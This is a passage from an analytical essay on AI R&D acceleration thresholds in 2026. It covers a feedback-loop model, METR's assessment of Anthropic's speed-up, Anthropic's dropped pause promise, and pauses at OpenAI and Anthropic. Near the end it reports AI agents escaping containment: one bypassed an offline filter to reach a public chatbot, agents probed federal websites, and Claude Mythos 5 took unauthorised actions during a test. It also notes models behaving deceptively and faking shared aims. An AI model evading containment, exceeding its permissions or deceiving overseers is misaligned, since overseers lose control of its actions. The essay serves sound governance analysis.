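How much the timing matters depends on how quickly the loop accelerates. A small model illustrates this, using numbers chosen for convenience.

Let *A* be the level of AI software, starting at 1. When *A* doubles, the same chips can do what would previously have taken twice as many. Suppose the growth rate of *A* depends on how good the software already is:

*g* = *g*₀ · *A*^*k*

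Here *g*₀ is the initial growth rate, and *k* describes the feedback. If *k* is zero, the growth rate stays constant. If *k* is above zero, growth speeds up as the software improves, and if it is below zero, growth slows.

Let *R* be the current growth rate divided by the original one, so that *R* = 2 means double the old pace. Since *R* = *A*^*k*, it grows *k* times as fast as *A* does, which gives d*R*/d*t* = *k* · *g*₀ · *R*². The time for the pace to rise from *R*₁ to *R*₂ times the original is therefore

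(1/*R*₁ − 1/*R*₂) / (*k* · *g*₀).

If software doubles every year at first, *g*₀ is about 0.69.

| Change in pace | Weak feedback (*k* = 0.25) | Strong feedback (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| From the original pace to 2 times | 35 months | 9 months |
| From 2 to 3 times | 12 months | 3 months |
| From 3 to 5 times | 9 months | 2 months |
| From 5 to 10 times | 7 months | under 2 months |

Each step takes less time than the one before, even though the later steps are larger. In the model, the pace eventually becomes infinite. No real process does that, so some limit outside the model has to take effect first. If a threshold is triggered when the pace is *R* times the old pace, then 1 − 1/*R* of the time until the model's pace becomes infinite has already passed, whatever the strength of the feedback. That is half the time at double the old pace, and four-fifths at five times the old pace.

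Anthropic's doubling is therefore a much better trigger than OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, though still not an early one. OpenAI also requires the faster pace to last several months. In the model with strong feedback, progress reaches five times the old pace only three and a half months before the loop ends, so the lagging indicator might not apply until the loop had ended.

Suppose a developer needs a year to build security that can keep out state attackers, and starts when progress reaches double the old pace. With weak feedback, progress is about three times the old pace by the time the security is ready, and software has improved more than fivefold during the year, compared with twofold at the old pace. With strong feedback, the developer runs out of time in less than nine months. Progress speeds up on a timeline proportional to the initial doubling time, so it would take half as long to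 reach each of these points if software initially doubled every six months.

An earlier trigger would give the developer more time. If it started work when progress reached 1.2 times the old pace, it would gain almost two years with weak feedback and almost six months with strong feedback. But nobody may be able to detect a 20 percent speed-up. The critical essay cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training methods take between 4.5 and 14.3 months to become twice as efficient. That is a threefold range in pace, which could hide even a doubling. A company has better data about its own models than outsiders do, and detecting a change in a trend can be easier than measuring the trend exactly. Even so, if a threshold is early enough to leave plenty of time, it might well be too early for anyone to tell when they had crossed it.

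### Does the loop speed up or fade?

Two effects determine *k*. Better AI software can do more research, which speeds up progress. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, which slows it down. Economists describe the balance with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research, and the amount it does rises in proportion to the quality of the software, then

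*k* = 1 − 1/*r*.

The loop accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below.

In 2025 Davidson, who had modelled takeoff at Open Philanthropy, and Tom Houlden estimated *r* for the point when AI first fully automates AI research. They used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. In the illustration above, the middle value gives a *k* of about 0.17, and progress takes 17 months to go from two to three times the old pace. At the top of the range, this takes four months. At the bottom, *k* is negative and progress slows down.

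The estimates include both a feedback loop that slows to a stop and one that would overwhelm any developer's safeguards. Davidson and Houlden thought there was about a 60 percent chance that automated research would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten. Part of this acceleration comes from the sudden increase in research effort when AI takes over from people, so it doesn't depend entirely on feedback.

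These figures are informed guesses. The historical data come from human researchers, whose numbers grew along with the computing power they used, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from more thinking and how much from more experiments. If it came mostly from experiments, adding millions of AI researchers without adding chips would achieve much less than these estimates suggest.

### Chips, experiments and the tasks left to people

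In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether research labour can substitute for computing power. In their basic model it can, so a company with far more researchers could make do with fewer experiments. In a second model, which accounted for how large experiments on the most advanced systems have become, labour and computing power were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold back research however many researchers a company had. The conclusion therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to be large.

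Other work from 2025, by Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that some algorithmic advances help more as models get larger. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments and a survey of other research, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the rest came from advances that depend on model size, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If future advances are similar, AI researchers with limited computing power may be unable to recognise a great idea when they test it on a small model.

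Time is a constraint as well as chips. A training run that takes three months will delay a brilliant researcher as long as a mediocre one. Suppose that a share *f* of a research project's time goes on steps that AI can't shorten, and that AI makes everything else *s* times faster. The whole project then goes

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

times as fast. If half the time goes on such steps, even infinitely fast AI could only double the pace. Any real AI would fall slightly short, so Anthropic would never quite observe the doubling in its threshold. To reach OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, those steps would have to take up less than a fifth of the time.

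The same arithmetic applies to work that only people can do, such as deciding which results to trust or which research direction should get a year of the company's computing power. Evidence from 2026 fits this. The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products, yet the company says its research is not yet twice as fast. If AI had made writing code almost instantaneous, this would mean that at least half of research time goes to other work.

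But bottlenecks can shift. AI can choose experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Companies also keep buying chips. The share of research time that AI can't shorten today is a poor guide to what that share will be in two years, especially when companies are working hard to reduce it.

The threshold matters even if these bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion, although skeptics of an explosion sometimes cite them as a reason not to worry about the threshold. If the feedback loop levels off at double the old pace of progress, every safety buffer that a developer measured in months of ordinary progress lasts half as long. But because the pace levels off, the developer has a chance to enlarge its buffers and catch up.

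Views about takeoff also affect whether a developer thinks it has crossed the threshold. Suppose two people at Anthropic look at the same data, which show research going 1.5 times as fast as before. One thinks *r* is about 3 and expects the pace to double within months. The other thinks chips will limit the pace and expects it to level off. Under the current definition, the first should conclude that the company has crossed the threshold and the second that it hasn't. Supporters of if-then commitments hoped that people who disagreed about takeoff could still agree on what a test result required, but these two would have to agree about takeoff first.

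## The speed-up of AI research in 2026 and Anthropic's threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reached its threshold for faster AI research, the first known case of a company crossing such a threshold. It based the decision on a forecast. Three months earlier, it had said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Between the two announcements, an outside evaluator spent eleven weeks inside the company trying to measure that pace.

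### From "not yet" to "met"

In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The company had also overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR asked for measures that would give earlier warning.

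Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the version Anthropic kept private gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

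Anthropic's next statements appeared in the draft prospectus for its public share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions. In the first, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR published two reports on the subject three days later.

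On 9 November, in the technical document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in the third version of the prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

These two statements are compatible because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only those pages would not have known about the decision two days after it was made.

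### What METR measured

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try these models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

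METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The original plan included checking how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

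The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. If scores rise by twice as many points a year as before, progress by this measure is twice as fast. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
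|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including recent unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The result also depends on what analysts assume about the distribution of task difficulty, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

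The estimated speed-up also depends on when the analyst thinks the pace changed. In April, when Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the trend, Anthropic tried two starting points. The pace had risen 1.9-fold if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3-fold if it began with Claude Opus 4.6, because the new trend then covered only two months. At that point a sceptic could reasonably have called Mythos Preview a one-off jump.

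Later models made a lasting change more likely, but many of them were not public. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thought anyone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise not changed.

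METR's staff did not all agree on the overall judgement, and the range they considered plausible is wide. A safety buffer equal to six months of progress at the old pace would last just over four and a half months if progress were 1.3 times as fast, but only two months if it were three times as fast.

### What Anthropic redacted

The judgement also rests on evidence the public can't check. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

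Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

This is a serious reason, since a published shortcut could shorten the warning time at every company. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

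The secrecy also makes it harder for optimists and pessimists to agree on a result, because they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. METR said readers were relying on that judgement more than would be ideal. It also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised the redactions.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR roughly guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

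Brinsa writes that one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described early "signs of life".

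Employees' estimates of their own productivity were much higher than METR's estimate of the company's progress. The Decoder reports that the median respondent in a March survey of 130 employees estimated that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold. In informal polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Anthropic's developers were also producing eight times as much code as before the company introduced coding agents, but Anthropic said this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

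METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence. Even so, a twelvefold gain for individuals would be compatible with a doubling for the company. If AI makes part of the work 12 times faster but the whole process only twice as fast, about 45 percent of the original time must have been spent on things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for training runs.

That would limit any further gain to about 2.2 times the old pace unless Anthropic also found ways to shorten the remaining work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how it expects to shorten that work.

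### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold in July?

METR's other report of 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the models in the August Risk Report, which had a cutoff date of 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

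Using figures from the private version of the Risk Report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted version. She reached a different conclusion about the situation in November, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the published evidence appeared to show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

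The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. If the pace was about as likely to be above 1.9 as below it, the chance that it had doubled was somewhat less than half. It is odd for a company's obligations to depend on such a small difference.

People could still disagree even with perfect data, because the policy compares progress with two baselines. One is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. For AI to double the pace, with its share of the increase still at 80 percent, progress would have to reach almost 2.7 times the old pace.

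The threshold is easier to meet as Cotra summarizes it. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. METR's figures come close to meeting the first condition, but the earlier period METR used for comparison may have included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If so, a comparison with the company's fastest earlier period would give a smaller increase.

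### What the determination required Anthropic to do

The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, so the company could act before settling these disputes. This is the right kind of rule if measurements come late. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and its forecasts are among the redactions. It has given no public reason for someone who thinks a chip shortage will limit AI research to accept the forecast.

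Once it had met the threshold, Anthropic had to pursue a set of goals:

- It should record all critical AI development, a state it calls "eyes on everything", and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems.
- It should carry out ambitious security research.
- It should assess its models' alignment systematically, by studying their inner workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
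- It should make its internal testing better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programs combined.

Anthropic must also describe its progress and findings in its Risk Reports, subject to external review. Central records seem especially useful because the company warned investors that it might lose track of parts of its own work as AI did more of it.

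None of these goals requires Anthropic to pause training, hold back a model or reach a particular level of security by a particular date. The company also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its 2025 policy did require security against theft by states at a similar threshold. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run, which these goals did not require.

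The goals may still have some legal force, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. But it would be hard to show that a company had failed to pursue "ambitious" research. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would publish more.

### Different answers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI

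Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of model ability had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

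Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

Both accounts could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI may be contributing a great deal while the overall pace stays the same. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains that came after the October report. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but a steady trend doesn't prove that AI is contributing little.

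OpenAI's evidence points to a much larger change. On 22 November the company published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which records how well its models predicted the company's own code at the end of pretraining. METR (2026) used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

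Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in computation shrinks the reducible part of the loss by about the same percentage each year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. If the reducible part started at 1 and shrank by a tenth each year, it would fall by 0.1 in the first year and 0.09 in the second. A sevenfold faster fall therefore probably reflects something besides the usual growth in computation. OpenAI said that AI could conceivably bring many advances in quick succession in this stage of training as soon as 2027.

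Loss is a poor guide to particular abilities, and this was the loss on only one kind of text, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast as before. But a developer can measure loss during training, before it has a finished model to test, so a change in the trend can appear in loss earlier than in an index of test scores.

The choice of measure could have large consequences, because OpenAI would have to pause development after several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. If OpenAI judged progress only by how fast loss falls, it might already have reached that point. Google DeepMind's index, by contrast, shows nothing unusual. The two companies' real rates of progress may well differ, but they don't share a measure that would show by how much.

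### How early was the warning?

The order of events fits the gradualist view. AI sped up research while people were still doing most of the important work, and Anthropic and METR had time to study the change before progress ran out of control. The determination also came before Anthropic had a model that seemed close to replacing its research staff, so the warning came from the test of speed rather than the test of ability.

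But the speed-up surprised people who watch for it professionally. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

It also takes time to recognise a change in the trend. Suppose a company's scores rise by 15 points a year and the pace then doubles to 30. After three months, its latest model will be less than four points above the old trend, which could easily be normal variation between models. After six months, the gap will be 7.5 points and much harder to dismiss. By then the company will have made a year's progress at the old pace and used up two safety buffers that were each supposed to last six months.

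Outside review adds a further delay. METR's assessment of the models of 15 July appeared 16 weeks later. At twice the old pace, 16 weeks brings more than seven months of ordinary progress. Tests are also becoming less useful. Two weeks after the assessment, METR staff reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

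The time left depends on whether the pace is still rising. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The simple model of the feedback loop gives a similar answer. In that model, the pace doubles halfway to the point where it becomes infinite, so if doubling took about a year, about a year remains.

If progress has instead settled at twice the old pace, developers can still catch up. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average for the whole period since October 2025, so it can't show which of these is happening.

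In 2023, Paul Christiano expected clear warning signs before a catastrophe, but he does not seem reassured by this one. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

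## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the assumption that warnings lead to action

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its broader promise to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI research, its policy required it to stop only in narrow circumstances that depended on its competitors. No model had jumped past the company's tests, which had given some warning. The rewrite is therefore good evidence about the last of the four conditions, that people act on what the tests show.

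### What version 3.0 changed

Under the earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but each version allowed an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another company was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to admit how dangerous AI, including its own, had become and press the US government to act.

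Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of its models. It recommends that the industry go much further, so that even well-funded experts would be unlikely to misuse a model reliably or steal it. Some of the policy's recommendations for the industry were Anthropic's own commitments in earlier versions.

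Two new kinds of document partly replace the promise to pause. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic estimates the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

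Anthropic also rewrote the conditions for a delay, which now depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic has to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay until it has one |
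| Competitors are careful | There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | There is "strong evidence" that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

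In the first two situations, Anthropic says it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed". When it leads, the promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A model counts as highly capable if it could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of a large, top research team. For now, Anthropic judges this by its threshold for AI research, so a model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not trigger a delay.

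The conditions leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a rival with weak safeguards is three months behind. Neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all its competitors would be careful. Yet people most fear that companies will cut corners in this kind of race. The evidence would also be hard to get, because companies keep their internal models secret.

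In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. That was already true, and the clarification contains no commitment that outsiders could hold the company to.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic considered its first two and a half years with the policy a partial success. The policy had pushed it to build its weapons classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly didn't happen. The results near the thresholds were too ambiguous to support a strong public case, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth.

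Anthropic also doubted that it could build the safeguards for higher levels on its own. It cited the research organisation RAND, whose most demanding security standard is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND says meeting that standard is "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from the national security community.

Karnofsky, who pushed for the change for about a year and led the rewriting, put more weight on flaws in the original design. He recalled three goals from 2023: to make developers work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that could later become law, and to build agreement about the risks. He wrote that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of promising one. His earlier writing supports this account, since it presented government action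 as the main route to safety and allowed for escape clauses. But Karnofsky was not a neutral judge of the new policy, since he worked at Anthropic and was married to its president.

In Karnofsky's account, the promise had started to do harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build protection against state attackers in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were still below the thresholds or that the safeguards were on track, although he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments.

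This problem affects any if-then commitment in which the developer judges its own models. The more burdensome the promised action, the stronger the developer's incentive not to find that the condition triggering it has been met. A strict promise can therefore make the test results less trustworthy.

Anthropic's argument about competition is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. A simple calculation shows how much the argument requires. Suppose there are *n* similar companies, each creating the same small risk, and one of them does safety research that cuts every company's risk by a share *c* for as long as it stays in the race. Measured in units of one company's risk without that research, the total is

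- *n*(1 − *c*) if the careful company stays, and
- *n* − 1 if it pauses.

Staying is safer only if *c* is greater than 1/*n*. The research has to cut everyone's risk by more than a third if there are three companies, or by more than a tenth if there are ten. So the argument gets stronger as the number of rivals grows, but with only a few leading companies, it requires the careful one to have a great deal of influence on the others.

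The calculation leaves out the chance that a pause would persuade other companies or governments to slow down. Karnofsky, however, thought that while the evidence remained ambiguous, a company that paused alone would look as though it was crying wolf, and some rivals would see an opportunity. The calculation also treats the pause as permanent, but a company that stopped for a month would lose much less influence than one that stopped for years.

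### Was it a broken promise?

The fullest criticism is Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before the promise came due, but thought it had still broken promises people had relied on. He also pointed out that the change expanded an old exception rather than just making it more prominent. Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards when a less careful rival was about to cross a threshold and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small, but under the new policy it could cross a threshold first.

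Much of the dispute is about what Anthropic's employees had led people to believe. In 2023, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft it, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Hubinger answered in 2026 that he had been explaining what the conditions were and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them.

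That defence is accurate in that Anthropic had always said it could revise the policy. But a promise to pause is worth little if the company can withdraw it as soon as a pause becomes likely. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thought version 3.0 was an improvement, conceded that the company and many of its staff, including himself, had made the old commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism.

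Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause simply because it had said it would. Habryka thought Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but he considered the old policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it. He still wanted the company held to account for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz expected the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, because the most safety-minded developer had now endorsed the reasoning behind the race.

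Other critics objected that Anthropic described politics as something it couldn't influence. One commenter argued that Dario Amodei had helped to create the lack of political will by dismissing a pause in his essays. Williams and Freund made a milder version of the point, writing that if only strong regulation can solve the problem of competition, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. The company later moved in that direction. In June it called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

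Williams and Freund, who published their assessment at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), first reacted rather negatively to the policy but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the third. Using the exception would reward the company for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

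They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have credibly signaled danger, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable and then justified going ahead would cause much less alarm. They also worried that other companies would weaken their promises without adding the new reports. The Future of Life Institute later found weaker pledges at three other companies, but this does not show that Anthropic's rewrite caused them.

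### Which assumption failed?

The rewrite is poor evidence against continuous progress. Anthropic's models had approached the thresholds for weapons and AI research over several generations, and the company had noticed. Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the earlier trend, arrived only in April, after Anthropic had dropped the promise.

Besides the unwillingness to act, the tests gave ambiguous answers, which is a failure of the third condition. Anthropic also expected to have perhaps two years before it needed safeguards that could take much longer to build. That is too little warning even if every test works, and an if-then commitment then depends entirely on the developer's willingness to delay. Anthropic gave up the delay when it was beginning to look necessary.

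Gradual progress may even make people less likely to act. A sudden jump from useless to expert would be hard to dispute, but when each model is only slightly better than the last, developers get another ambiguous result every few months, and no single one seems to justify stopping. METR's Chris Painter feared that without fixed thresholds, danger would rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm, which he called a "frog-boiling" effect.

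Thresholds were supposed to prevent this by settling in advance when to stop. But Thomas said it had proved extremely hard to specify sharp thresholds years ahead. RSPs needed progress to be gradual enough to give a warning, but they also needed a point at which the warning became unmistakable, which is harder to find when progress is smoother.

The episode is therefore consistent with the belief that AI will improve in small steps. It counts much more against the expectation that visible steps would lead to agreement and restraint, which was an important part of the 2023 theory of broad consent. It gives little support to Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden jump, but more to his separate claim that people respond badly even to visible dangers.

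Anthropic did act on ambiguous evidence in May 2025, when it activated its weapons safeguards. Those safeguards were expensive, but Anthropic could still release its new model the same day. The record suggests that warnings can lead a company to adopt safeguards it can afford, but are much less likely to make it stop.

### Triggers chosen in hindsight

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that developers have already ignored many good reasons to stop. It describes promises that people might have written in 2020, under which companies would pause if an AI behaved deceptively, pretended to share its developers' aims, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act independently. AI models have since done all of these things or come close, and development has continued. The essay concludes that companies should act as though they had made these promises, pausing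 at least until safety researchers agree on which safeguards the warning signs require, and then putting those safeguards in place.

But nobody agreed to these thresholds. An essayist who chooses triggers afterwards knows which ones models have reached and can leave out the rest. Some would also have been far too low. Ordinary coding assistants now act independently to some degree, so a promise to stop when models could do that would have halted development long before they could do catastrophic damage. The essay answers that companies should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof. That position is reasonable, but it needs a separate defence because imaginary promises don't support it.

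A threshold that Anthropic actually set illustrates the essay's point better. Anthropic's first policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. It said it had included self-copying partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more, and that it no longer thought the level it had chosen required such strong safeguards.

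Anthropic may well have been right. But if developers decide each time they near a warning sign that it matters less than they thought, no threshold will stop them. If they are really learning from experience, they should sometimes find a sign more worrying than they expected and tighten their rules. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, though only after a break-in.

### OpenAI's pauses, and one at Anthropic

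In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Less than six months later, OpenAI stopped some of its work, partly because of a written threshold.

The first stoppage came after the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided task by task what could safely resume. Later, it announced restrictions on Astra on 7 August and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI gave both the break-in and the possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

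A second incident led to the September pause. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an AI agent that was learning to search a stored copy of the web. On 20 September, the agent found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped that training run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

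OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The full pause may have lasted only about six days, because Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites.

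Anthropic also paused, despite having dropped its promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. By 2 September it had disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the pause to two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

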